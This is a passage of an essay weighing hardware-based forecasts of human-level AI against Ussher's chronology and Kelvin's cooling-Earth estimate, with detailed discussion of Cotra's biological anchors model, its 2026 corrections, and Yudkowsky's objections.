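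The critics' remark that the source doesn't contain the answer could also mean either that the source gives no date or that the date it gives is wrong, and biblical scholars have disagreed about which applies to Genesis. In 1890 the Princeton theologian William Henry Green argued that the Bible provides no data for a chronology before Abraham and that its writers never meant to date the Creation. If so, Ussher extracted a date from a record made for another purpose. Barr thinks the writers did mean to date the Creation and believed the ages they gave, in ordinary years. He considers the figures "literally intended" but not literally true, so Ussher found the date that was in the text, although it was false. The hardware forecast is closer to what Green describes, because Gordon Moore was writing about the cost of electronic components, and others later used his trend to estimate when machines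 would think.

A critic who invokes Ussher may therefore mean that computing power has no bearing on when machines will think, that it matters but the calculation omits software, or only that the date is more exact than the inputs allow. A forecaster can make one of these mistakes without making the others.

### Is computing power irrelevant?

The philosopher John Searle made a related objection in his 1999 review of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. He argued that more computing power was "just irrelevant" to creating a conscious machine, and assumed for the sake of argument that computers would become as powerful as Kurzweil expected and do everything he predicted. The review doesn't mention Ussher.

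Searle argued that a computer manipulates symbols by rules without understanding them. He imagined a man who doesn't know chess, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in symbols that stand for positions on a board, and the man looks up which symbols to pass back. If the book is good enough, he wins without knowing that he is playing chess. Working faster from a longer book would help him win more often, but he still wouldn't understand the game. Searle also compared a simulated brain with a simulated stomach, which nobody expects to digest a pizza. He had no objection in principle to an artificial conscious system, but he thought its builders would have to reproduce whatever in the brain causes consciousness. Nobody knew what that was, and building faster chips would not help them find out.

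If Searle is right, a hardware date for consciousness is worth about as much as Ussher's date for the Creation. Kurzweil invited the objection by using "spiritual" to mean conscious. But human-level machine intelligence concerns what work a machine can do, and Searle conceded nearly everything on that point. He allowed that a chess computer is more intelligent than Garry Kasparov in what he called a metaphorical sense, because it produces better results. That sense is enough for forecasting when machines will do most intellectual work.

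Searle's description of Deep Blue suggests that computing power contributed to the result of the match but was not enough by itself. He named as the machine's advantage its ability to examine 200 million positions a second, whereas a good human player might consider a few hundred in all. He also stressed the work of the programmers, who had to write a function that scored each final position and who claimed to use about 8,000 factors in it.

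One test of whether evidence is relevant is whether it would change if the facts did. If the Universe had formed a billion years earlier, Genesis would still give the same ages, because its writers could not have known anything about the real date. But if computers had stopped improving in 1970, Deep Blue would not have beaten Kasparov in 1997. Hardware, unlike a genealogy, is one of the causes of the event being dated, so the comparison with Genesis fails in this respect, at least for machines that do intellectual work.

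Knowing that thinking machines will need computing power does little to help a forecaster date their arrival. They will also need electricity, and nobody dates their arrival from the construction of power stations. To get a date from one cause, a forecaster has to know how much of it is enough and whether everything else will be in place by then.

### The missing software

If a machine needs suitable software as well as brain-level hardware, it will not think until both are ready, and the growth of computing power dates only the hardware. Moravec and others reasonably thought that better hardware would make the software arrive sooner, but a forecaster who relies on this has to know how much sooner.

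Kurzweil did give an estimate for the software. He accepted that brute force was not enough and that people would also have to discover a set of formulas that underlie intelligence. In the passage that Searle quotes, evolution took a few billion years to find the answer, people had made "a good start in a few thousand years", and they would probably finish in a few more decades. This looks like an extrapolation, since each period is much shorter than the one before, but nobody had measured the progress being extrapolated. To estimate the time remaining, Kurzweil needed to know what fraction of the formulas people had found by 1999, and he had no way to count the ones they had not found.

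His 2045 date also rests partly on what AI Impacts calls a guess about how much machine computing would disrupt human society, a number nobody had measured.

Ussher also had gaps to fill, and he seems to have filled them better than the early hardware forecasters did. He looked for overlapping reigns when the list of kings did not add up, and to find dates BC he used Babylonian, Greek and Roman records, which did not depend on the Bible. The forecasters had no comparable record of progress towards the software of a mind. They argued from brain scanning, learning machines and the robot market that the software would come soon, and then adopted roughly the date implied by their hardware forecasts.

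Omitting software from a hardware forecast is a different defect from Ussher's, though. Even with a complete biblical record, Ussher would have had the wrong age for the world, because the patriarchs' ages were not evidence of it. A hardware forecast would be good if it included a sound estimate for the software.

### More exact than the evidence

In the preface to his book, Ussher put the time from the Creation to the first midnight of AD 1 at 4,003 years, 70 days and 6 hours. The versions of Genesis differ by 935 years on the time from the Creation to the Flood alone. Ussher got the day and the hour from outside the genealogies. He believed the world began in autumn, when the Jewish year starts, and on a Sunday, since God rested on the seventh day, so he used astronomical tables to find the Sunday nearest the autumn equinox of 4004 BC. With a different version of Genesis, he could have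 followed the same steps and named a day in another year just as exactly.

People found this exactness persuasive. Luther complained that the years could not be counted with certainty from other histories. His colleague Philip Melanchthon considered the careful record of years a singular glory of the church. Barr explains that, because no human memory could reach back so far, people took the precise figures to show that the Bible was divinely inspired. A sceptic could have cited the same limit of memory to question how the writers knew the figures.

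The comparison with biblical chronology fits Kurzweil best among the hardware forecasters, because he named single years, 2029 and 2045. Moravec named a decade for cheap brain-level hardware, and Bostrom gave ranges of dates because he was unsure how much computing power human-level intelligence would require.

Widening a forecast's range covers only the doubts that the forecaster has thought of. If Ussher had dated creation to between 6000 and 3500 BC, he would have covered almost every date that his fellow scholars proposed and still have been wrong by a factor of more than a million. His range would have allowed for doubt about how to read Genesis, but not about whether Genesis could date creation at all. In the same way, a range of brain estimates from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second allows for doubt about how much computing the brain does, but not for the possibility that a machine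 with that much computing still lacks something else.

Agreement among forecasters can mislead for a similar reason. The chronologists arrived at dates within a few centuries of one another because they used much the same method on much the same text. Moravec and Kurzweil both predict cheap brain-level hardware in the 2020s, but they do so by extending the same long fall in the price of computing. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between forecasts based on unrelated data would be.

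### Checking a forecast along the way

People can check a hardware forecast before its final date by comparing this year's price of computing with the curve, which gives it a clear advantage over a genealogy. Ussher's readers had no similar check for the centuries before written records. The evidence against his date had to come from other fields, and it came slowly. Luminet mentions the discovery that Egypt already had established cities in 4000 BC, and the fossils that naturalists found in the Alps in the early 18th century.

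Forecasts about AI can go out of date much faster than Ussher's chronology. In the early 2020s the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast that also starts from estimates of computing power. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits it with predicting the current AI boom but judges that its central date, in the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible". Whether or not that judgment is right, Ussher's readers could not have made a similar one about his chronology within a few years.

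Still, checking the curve tests only the hardware forecast. Ussher's dates for the sixth century BC were nearly right, but that was no evidence for his date of the Creation, because the early part of his chronology rested on a different kind of record. A forecaster can likewise be right about the price of computing for forty years without having tested the premise that brain-level computing is enough for human-level intelligence. The first real test of that premise comes at the date forecast for the hardware. Even then, if the forecaster promised intelligence "soon after" the hardware, it will be some years before anyone can call the forecast wrong.

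### Kelvin and the cooling Earth

The hardware forecast seems closer to the attempts to date the Earth by its heat than to those based on Genesis. Luminet describes an early attempt by the 18th-century French naturalist Buffon, who heated cannonballs until they were red hot, measured how long they took to cool, and concluded that the Earth was 74,832 years old. His evidence was much better than Ussher's, since a ball of hot rock does cool at a rate that depends on its size, but the last two or three digits of his figure were no better supported than Ussher's hour of the day.

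In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, did the calculation properly. He assumed that the Earth had begun as a uniformly hot ball and had lost heat ever since by conduction through solid rock. Such a ball cools from the outside in. Just after it forms, the temperature rises very steeply below the surface, and as the cold spreads downwards the rise becomes more gradual. Miners knew how fast the temperature rose with depth, so Kelvin could work out how long the cooling had taken:

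age = T² ÷ (π × κ × G²)

Here T is the original temperature, κ measures how readily heat spreads through rock, and G is the rise in temperature with depth today. Kelvin took 7,000 degrees Fahrenheit for T, 400 square feet per year for κ and one degree per 50 feet for G. These values give about 98 million years. He knew the inputs were uncertain and allowed for anything from 20 million to 400 million.

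The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, some 46 times Kelvin's best figure and far outside his range. His physics was sound but incomplete. Hot rock deep inside the Earth flows very slowly and carries heat towards the surface, which keeps the temperature gradient steep for much longer than conduction alone would. Kelvin's former assistant John Perry pointed out in 1895 that if heat moved more easily through the interior, the Earth could be billions of years old. Radioactive decay, which nobody knew about in 1862, supplies additional heat. Kelvin grew more confident without correcting his largest omission, and by 1897 he had narrowed his range and favoured 20 to 40 million years.

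Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age resembles the hardware forecast in ways that Ussher's chronology doesn't. Kelvin used relevant measurements, his equation was correct for the case he described, and he gave a range. He went wrong because he left out a process that mattered. He could not have discovered it by measuring temperature, thermal diffusivity and the geothermal gradient more carefully, just as forecasters cannot learn how long the software will take by measuring doubling times more carefully.

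The parallel with Kelvin is not exact, and one difference favors the forecasters. Kelvin did not think that anything important was missing, while Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil all knew that they needed software and said so. But Kelvin had a law of physics connecting temperature with age, and nobody has a comparable law connecting operations per second with intelligence.

### Religious motives

Some critics say that belief in a coming singularity is itself a kind of religion, a different complaint that is easy to confuse with the comparison to Ussher. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord ask what could justify belief in something momentous and so far unseen. They distinguish rationalists, who ask for deductive proofs or arguments, from empiricists, who ask for direct perception, and fideists, who believe without evidence or even against it. They find no good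 argument that the singularity will come within, say, a century, and nobody has perceived it. They conclude that its believers are fideists, and that fideism may be acceptable in religion but not in science.

The three categories leave little room for the way people usually judge the future. An insurer can't prove or observe next year's house fires in advance, but estimates their number from past data and a reason to think that next year will be similar. Bringsjord and Bringsjord allow a moderate rationalism, which accepts an "evident" argument in place of a proof. A hardware forecast might qualify if its premises were good enough, but that depends on its assumptions about the threshold and the software. They also cited the observation that a sharp toddler could use language far better than any computer. Language models now hold long conversations with adults, so by the empiricist standard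 this observation no longer supports their case.

Geraci (2010), a scholar of religion, finds in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that the books of Moravec and Kurzweil follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In the ancient texts, good people suffer in a corrupt world until God, very soon, replaces it with a perfect one where they live forever in glorified bodies. In the modern books, people suffer because their bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Technology will soon free them by moving their minds into machines, and may bring back the dead by simulating them. Inevitable technological progress, with Moore's law as a leading example, takes the place of God's plan.

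Geraci contrasts this with Japan, where Buddhist and Shinto traditions have shaped different attitudes to robots. Shinto priests often performed a ceremony when Japanese factories brought in their first industrial robots. If people in two countries can attach such different hopes to similar machines, the promise of salvation probably doesn't come from the technology alone. Geraci makes a good case for the resemblance. He doesn't claim that it refutes the forecasts, and he treats the promises as important for public debate "whether or not they are plausible".

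A forecaster who longs for a certain result may choose convenient inputs or stop checking too early, which is a good reason to recheck the threshold and doubling time. But the longing doesn't show whether those figures are wrong. Kepler believed he could date the Creation, and he brought the same faith to his astronomical tables, which were very good and which Ussher probably used to find the equinox.

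Luminet's history of cosmology contains an even clearer case. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the Universe began as a "primeval atom". Luminet notes how much this recalls old myths in which the world hatches from an egg. Many astronomers disliked the metaphysical conclusions people drew from a beginning, and in 1948 Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold offered a theory in which the Universe had always existed. Either side could have accused the other of wishful thinking. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported faint background radiation from all over the sky, which fitted Lemaître's theory and ruled out its rival.

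## The case for hardware forecasts that allow for better algorithms

A forecaster who accepts that hardware forecasts leave out software can try to add it to the calculation. Early attempts were crude. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, wrote that in the hardware forecasts he had seen, every allowance for the difficulty of software seemed "pulled from one's gut". He and his colleagues at the Open Philanthropy Project gave such forecasts "very little weight".

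The same organisation published the fullest attempt to do better, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a very powerful AI model with the methods of 2020. She then allowed for better methods, cheaper chips and bigger budgets to work out when somebody could afford the training.

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. It differs from human-level machine intelligence, since many specialised systems might together transform the economy even if none of them could do most intellectual work. But Cotra based her estimate on a single model that would have this effect when people ran many copies of it. She thought such a model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, which makes her target fairly close to human-level machine intelligence.

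### From running a mind to training one

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil asked how fast a computer must be to run a mind. Some computers met that standard by the early 2020s. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) points to a Japanese supercomputer that could do 10^17 operations per second, ten times what Cotra thought a human-level AI would need, and asks why we don't already have ten such AIs.

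The essay's answer is that training a modern AI model takes far more computing than running it. A computer of the size used to run GPT-3 would have needed tens or hundreds of years to train it. Cotra therefore set her threshold in training compute instead of speed.

This also changes what the forecaster has to assume about software. Moravec had to assume that people would write very efficient programs. In Cotra's model, people only have to set up the training that finds the program, and harder software takes more computing to find. In a 2022 summary of the report, Epoch AI gives a reason to think computing was the bottleneck. Researchers had proposed many of the methods behind recent AI decades earlier, but these became competitive only when more computing was available.

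### Six estimates of the training compute

Cotra's model starts by estimating that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second. The brain has up to 10^15 synapses, each synapse passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal counts as perhaps one operation. Cotra then multiplied this by ten, partly because machines tend to use energy less efficiently than their natural counterparts. The trained model would thus need 10^16 operations per second, which is within the range Bostrom gave in 1998.

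To turn this speed into a total, she had to decide what in nature corresponds to training. She considered several answers, which she called anchors.

The simplest is a human lifetime. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby into an adult at peak productivity. During that time the brain performs

10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so this much computing cost around $10 million. It was only ten times the amount DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft.

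Cotra did not believe that 10^24 operations would be enough, so she multiplied the figure by a thousand, a choice she described as somewhat arbitrary. GPT-3 had been trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar had played StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes, yet neither was close to transforming the economy. Babies may also inherit a grasp of faces, objects and language that a machine has to learn.

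Cotra then made a second adjustment, reasoning that if a fairly cheap training run could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have done it already. She ruled out everything below 10^23 operations and discounted everything up to 10^27, which raised the median for the lifetime anchor to 10^28. This argument assumes that companies would have known what to build, which is far from certain. The final median is 10,000 times the biological estimate of 10^24, and that increase came from Cotra's judgement.

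The evolution anchor covers all the computing that animal brains have done since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system might do 10,000 operations per second. With 10^21 such creatures alive at any time over about 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 operations. By her estimates, all living humans together do slightly less computing per second than all nematodes.

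The genome anchor is based on the size of human DNA, which holds only about 750 megabytes. Evolution found the brain by searching among sets of instructions this short, and researchers might be able to search for a model in the same way. The model would then need only as many parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, as the genome has bytes. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such a compact model. She found the anchor more plausible as a guide to how much of the training would have to involve long tasks.

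The last three anchors assume an ordinary neural network, the kind of model behind GPT-3, scaled up until it does 10^16 operations per second. It would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training compute then depends on the horizon, roughly the time a model must run before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word of a text, that is about a second. For running a company, it may be years. The formula is

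training compute = operations per second × horizon in seconds × number of data points

A model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points. A network as large as the brain needs very roughly one data point per parameter. With a horizon of one year, or 3 × 10^7 seconds, the result is 10^16 × 3 × 10^7 × 3 × 10^14, or about 10^38 operations.

Whether the horizon has to be so long depends on how machines can acquire the ability to learn quickly. Evolution seems to have selected for that ability over many generations, which suggests that machines would need training tasks lasting months or years. But Cotra listed several ways to shorten those tasks. A model might imitate people, learn from human approval of each small step, or learn short pieces of reasoning that it can chain together.

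She gave each anchor a weight, her probability that it came closest to the smallest amount of computing that would work:

| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
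| Neural network, long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% |

The bottom row, which is unusual in a hardware forecast, gives the chance that even as much computing as evolution used would not be enough. In that case, Cotra assumed no transformative AI this century. She thought a critic could defend 25 percent here, but she didn't see how anyone could defend 50. By her estimate, all of AlphaStar's training took less computing than our ancestors' nervous systems did in one second, yet the program was far more capable than the jellyfish-like creatures that first had neurons. Machine learning had evidently needed much less computing than evolution to produce at least some abilities.

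### Turning operations into years

Three trends determine when somebody can afford the training. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years and that algorithmic progress halves the computing needed about every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a limit of 1 percent of the largest economy's output. Cotra estimated that training AlphaStar cost about $1 million and expected the most expensive training run to reach $1 billion by 2025.

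With these rates, the lifetime anchor gives a date. In 2025, a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26. If the training still took 10^28, the largest run would be 25 times too small, or about 4.6 doublings short. Cheaper chips contribute 0.4 doublings a year and growing budgets 0.5. For this anchor, Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress, a halving every 3.5 years, which adds almost 0.3. The total is about 1.2 doublings a year:

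hardware date = 2025 + 4.6 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 2029

This calculation is simplified, because Cotra used a range of thresholds for each anchor and growth curves that gradually level off. But it shows that an error in the threshold matters even less here than in the older forecasts, since a tenfold error moves the date by less than three years. The medium-horizon network needs more than a million times as much computation as the lifetime anchor, and the same calculation gives a date of about 2044, or somewhat later once growth slows.

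Cotra combined all the anchors and estimated a 10 percent chance that somebody could afford to train a transformative model by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. These are still strictly hardware forecasts, but she also used them as a rough guide to when transformative AI would arrive, and rounded the median to 2050.

### Why Cotra gave a range

Cotra named the horizon as her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and that range alone changes the training compute by a factor of tens of millions. Readers could not have seen this uncertainty in a single date. The earliest and latest medians she considered plausible were 2040 and 2080.

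According to Epoch AI, she thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could delay it. She thought it understated the chance in later decades, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. She guessed that the two errors roughly cancelled out around the median of the distribution.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, made the more modest claim that the method can set rough limits on when transformative AI will arrive, even if it can't pick out a year. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. For example, if evolution-sized training runs would work and somebody will be able to afford one by a certain date, transformative AI probably won't arrive much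 later, because any cleverer method would get there sooner. In his summary for lay readers, Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, he treats the method's many assumptions as a reason to trust it less.

Cotra was open about her report's weak points. She released it as a draft in September 2020 and, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), warned that it might well contain errors and asked people not to share its main graphs on social media. She had spent little time on the evolution anchor, and of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, the economist David Roodman objected mainly to what he called the report's ecumenical approach.

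The agreement among her anchors is less impressive than it looks. Astral Codex Ten expressed unease that four of the six gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though the underlying estimates differed by up to seventeen orders of magnitude. The growth rates explain much of this clustering. At 1.2 to 1.4 doublings a year, a factor of ten takes only two and a half to three years, so even the thirteen orders of magnitude between the adjusted lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor amount to 30 to 36 years. The anchors share those rates, so an error in the rates would move all the dates in the same direction.

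### Cotra's later revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) restated the original result as roughly a 15 percent chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050, then moved her median to 2040. She attributed this ten-year change largely to further thought and conversations with other people, and less to events in the world. That is a legitimate way to correct a forecast, but no trend had broken, and the change came mostly from reconsidering judgements.

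Cotra later debated the question with two other forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. The summary in *AI Timelines* describes a disagreement about what happens when the easy growth in computing runs out. For a few years, companies could scale up by buying more of the chips already for sale. After that, they would have to wait for the chip industry to expand, which money can't speed up nearly as easily. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive before that point, while Cotra thought it would more likely arrive afterwards, when progress would be slower. This considerably widened the range of her forecast.

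### Which inputs were wrong

By 2026 there were enough data to check the rates. Astral Codex Ten published a retrospective in February, which relied on an analysis by John Crox. In 2025 Crox had compared the assumptions of a later version of the model with Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Most of his corrections apply to Cotra's version too. The important quantity is effective compute, the computing used in training multiplied by the improvement in algorithms:

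| | Assumed growth per year | Growth on the newer figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The assumed total is higher than the 2.3-fold to 2.6-fold that Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 imply, probably because she also expected spending to leap before 2025. She was nearly right about spending and the price of computing, and Astral Codex Ten credits her with more or less predicting the rush to build data centres. She did not account for companies also running their training for longer.

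Cotra's large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at 30 percent a year, compared with 200 percent in the newer figures. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computing later programs needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could aim directly at a narrow test but not at something that nobody had built yet.

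Later research suggested that the adjustment should have gone the other way. Progress was much faster on hard tasks, where there was still plenty to improve, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Even if Cotra had used the study's rate unchanged, her estimate would have been far too slow, because halving every 16 months means only 1.7-fold progress a year.

The medium-horizon anchor requires about 300 billion times as much computing as GPT-3 did. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 2020, it reaches that level in roughly 21 years. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes roughly 11 years, which gives 2031. Correcting only the assumption about algorithms shortens the 21 years to between 12 and 13, so that assumption accounts for most of the error.

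The published correction gives a similar date, although it starts from a different version of the model. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's version, the median fell another 13 years, to 2030. Astral Codex Ten remarks that 2030 matches current opinion, but this is weak support, since current opinion draws on the same trends.

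The anchors seem to have mattered less. According to Astral Codex Ten, a model that keeps only the medium-horizon anchor gives almost the same dates as the full model. The retrospective also treats the short horizon as refuted, because AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were moving on to tasks that take hours, without yet being transformative. That conclusion is premature, because Cotra's horizon describes the feedback a model gets in training, while the newer measurements describe how long a task it can finish afterwards. She had allowed that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer ones, so a model that can complete a day-long task may still have learned most of what it knows from short examples.

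It was hard to see in advance how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress. When Astral Codex Ten changed several inputs at once in 2022, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which made the model look robust partly because some of the changes offset each other. Faster algorithmic progress brought the date closer, while slower price falls and a lower limit on spending pushed it back.

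*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares some of Cotra's inputs with the median answers from a forecasting tournament. The participants expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra assumed, halving the computing requirement every 1.6 years. But they put the largest training run at only $35 million in the mid-2020s and expected spending to double only once every 8.4 years. With these figures, Cotra's model gave about a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050, compared with her 46 percent. The participants were more accurate than Cotra about algorithms, but they were so far off on spending that their overall forecast was worse.

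### What is left of the comparison with Ussher

Critics who compare hardware forecasts to biblical chronology may mean that computing power has no bearing on when machine intelligence will arrive. That charge was wrong even about the older forecasts, because computing power is one of the causes of machine intelligence. Cotra's forecast is also easier to correct, because others can check each of its inputs separately. Crox identified the input that was wrong, replaced it, and got a new date.

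The complaint about missing software is harder to dismiss. Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with an imaginary Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build spaceships. The Moon travels through space, so he looks up its size, notes that the length of ships doubles about every 18 years, and calculates when a ship will be as big as the Moon. With slightly fudged numbers, he also gets 2052. His mistake is to extrapolate size when he needs to know how rockets work.

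Cotra replies that computing power and understanding can partly replace each other. With enough computing power, people who had no idea how to build a mind could rerun something like evolution until one appeared. Anything they learn about minds reduces the computing power needed, and this reduction appears in the model as algorithmic progress. The Victorian has no such inefficient method available, because a ship cannot reach space however long it is.

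Cotra's model improves on the arguments of Moravec and Kurzweil, who could only offer reasons to hope that the software would arrive on time. It still depends on two assumptions that nobody has measured. The first is a 90 percent probability that 2020 methods would produce human-level AI with some amount of computing, affordable or not, up to the scale of evolution. The second is that new ideas steadily reduce the computing those methods need. Yudkowsky rejects the model largely because he expects AI's builders to use a different approach altogether. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such change had occurred by early 2026, and progress had stayed fairly smooth. That favours Cotra so far, though it can't settle what the remaining progress to human-level AI requires.

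Cotra avoided false precision much better than the forecasters who named a year. She left a fifth of the probability for dates after 2100 or never, partly to allow for the possibility that her whole framework was wrong. But her range was still too narrow. In her model, the chance of dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely was less than 10 percent. This was because, as Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out, she used single values instead of ranges for the rates at which computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve.

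*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra spent most of her time on the computing requirement, for which her estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on the growth rates. So she allowed for the possibility that the estimated requirement might be a billion times too low, but not that algorithms might become three times as efficient every year.

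## The case that computing power matters but gives no date

Cotra could have answered Hobbhahn's criticism by giving ranges for her growth rates as well. Yudkowsky thinks no such change would help. He argues that measuring brains doesn't show how much computing a machine will need.

He makes the case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* through invented conversations with Moravec, with an anonymous forecaster who adds up all the computing that evolution did, and with Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky wrote both sides, so his opponents' concessions prove nothing, but the argument doesn't depend on them. It has five steps:

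1. To date machine intelligence from computing power, a forecaster has to know how much computing its first builders will need.
2. Brains and machines use computing in very different ways.
3. A machine may therefore need many times more operations than a brain, or many times fewer, and nobody knows the ratio.
4. The ratio changes whenever researchers find a better method.
5. So no measurement of brains, or of the evolution that produced them, can fix the threshold, and without a threshold there is no date.

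Yudkowsky writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think roughly as broadly as a person. This is close enough to human-level machine intelligence for this argument.

### How brains and machines differ

A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything a brain does in the time it takes to recognise something needs at most about 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for its slowness by having billions of neurons work at once, whereas a chip can do billions of steps one after another in a second. A fast processor can do the work of many slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but many slow processors can't always replace a fast one, because some steps can't start until earlier ones have finished. Yudkowsky concludes that some tasks that take a brain an enormous number of operations should need little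 computation on a chip. Transistors are also exact while synapses are noisy, and an exact device can imitate a noisy one much more easily than the reverse.

He adds that the brain is wasteful. Before a neuron can fire again it has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane, and by his figure the brain spends about half a million times as much energy on computing as physics requires. He doubts that evolution did any better with the brain's algorithms for general intelligence, which are much younger than neurons. Jacob Cannell, a commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, thought instead that the brain was already about as efficient as practical computers can get. If Cannell is right, the point about energy is wrong, but the one about serial steps still holds.

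These differences suggest that someone who really understood minds could build one that uses fewer operations than a brain. But the first builders may not understand minds that well, and may need far more operations. Yudkowsky refuses to call the two possibilities equally likely, so he does not place the brain estimate in the middle of the range. His fictional Moravec objects that evolution is blind, so engineers with as much computing power as a brain should soon work out how to use it. Yudkowsky replies that, by the same reasoning, existing supercomputers should already have matched the vision and agility of spiders.

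Methods have also changed in ways that forecasters did not foresee. When Moravec wrote *Mind Children*, people programmed a chess machine and then ran it, and hardly anyone spent millions of times more computing on training a program than on using it. As late as 2007, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the results of 107 separate models. Its makers had no standard way to get a better answer by putting all that computing into one larger model. Forecasters then had little reason to project training compute, although that choice seemed natural when Cotra made it thirteen years later.

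Yudkowsky's shortest argument compares computing power with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects a computer to think as soon as engineers can supply it with 20 watts, because everyone can see that brains and chips use energy differently. He thinks comparing operations seems more sensible only because people know less about how brains and future machines use operations.

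This goes a little too far. If somebody knew which of the brain's operations mattered, a computer could in principle perform the same ones and behave the same way, so as many operations as the brain performs would be enough. The same isn't true of watts, since a computer that draws 20 watts may be far too weak. But a builder without software at least as efficient as the brain's could need more operations.

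### A known trend towards an unknown threshold

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a half-serious "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ a person needs to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Suppose the law is exactly true and the cleverest people have an IQ of 190. If the minimum is 200 now, the danger begins in 15 years. If it is 230, the danger begins in 60 years, and if it is 185, the danger has already begun. Nobody knows the minimum, so people can conclude from the law that the danger is growing but not when it will arrive. Yudkowsky argues that guessing the minimum in several different ways would not help if none of them had any connection with the real figure.

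AI differs from this example because billions of working human brains show that some finite amount of computing produces human intelligence, whereas nobody has ever seen a person destroy the world. The example fairly represents hardware forecasting only if the brain is almost useless as a guide to machines, which is the point in dispute.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a page on its website, *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, gives a version of the argument that does not involve brains. According to the page, a line that has risen steadily for years will often continue for another year or two, but it is hard to know which height of the line matters. For example, people can project perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, but they can't tell which level of perplexity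 goes with which level of skill at chess until they build the model and see how it plays. For the same reason, the book does not try to predict when somebody will train a model with 10^27 operations, or what would happen then.

Unlike the complaint about biology, this version applies to any forecast that projects a technical measure. It is weaker when people care about the measure itself. The organisation METR tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long each task would take a person. According to Astral Codex Ten, a group of forecasters called the AI Futures team guessed that AI would begin to improve itself in earnest once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. That threshold is still a guess, but anyone who has managed a project of that length can form an opinion about it, which is hard to do with perplexity or operations per second.

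### How widely the brain estimates differ

Estimates of the brain's computing power offer a way to test how much is really unknown. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, surveyed them for Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts, and sorted the estimates by method:

| Method | Calculation | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | Count the signals that pass through synapses and multiply by the operations needed to model each | 10^13 to 10^17 |
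| Function | Find how much computing a machine needs to do the work of one part of the brain, then scale up | 10^14 to 10^15 in typical examples |
| Energy | Divide the brain's 20 watts by the least energy that an irreversible operation can use | At most about 2 × 10^22 |
| Communication | Compare how fast brains and computers move information internally | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

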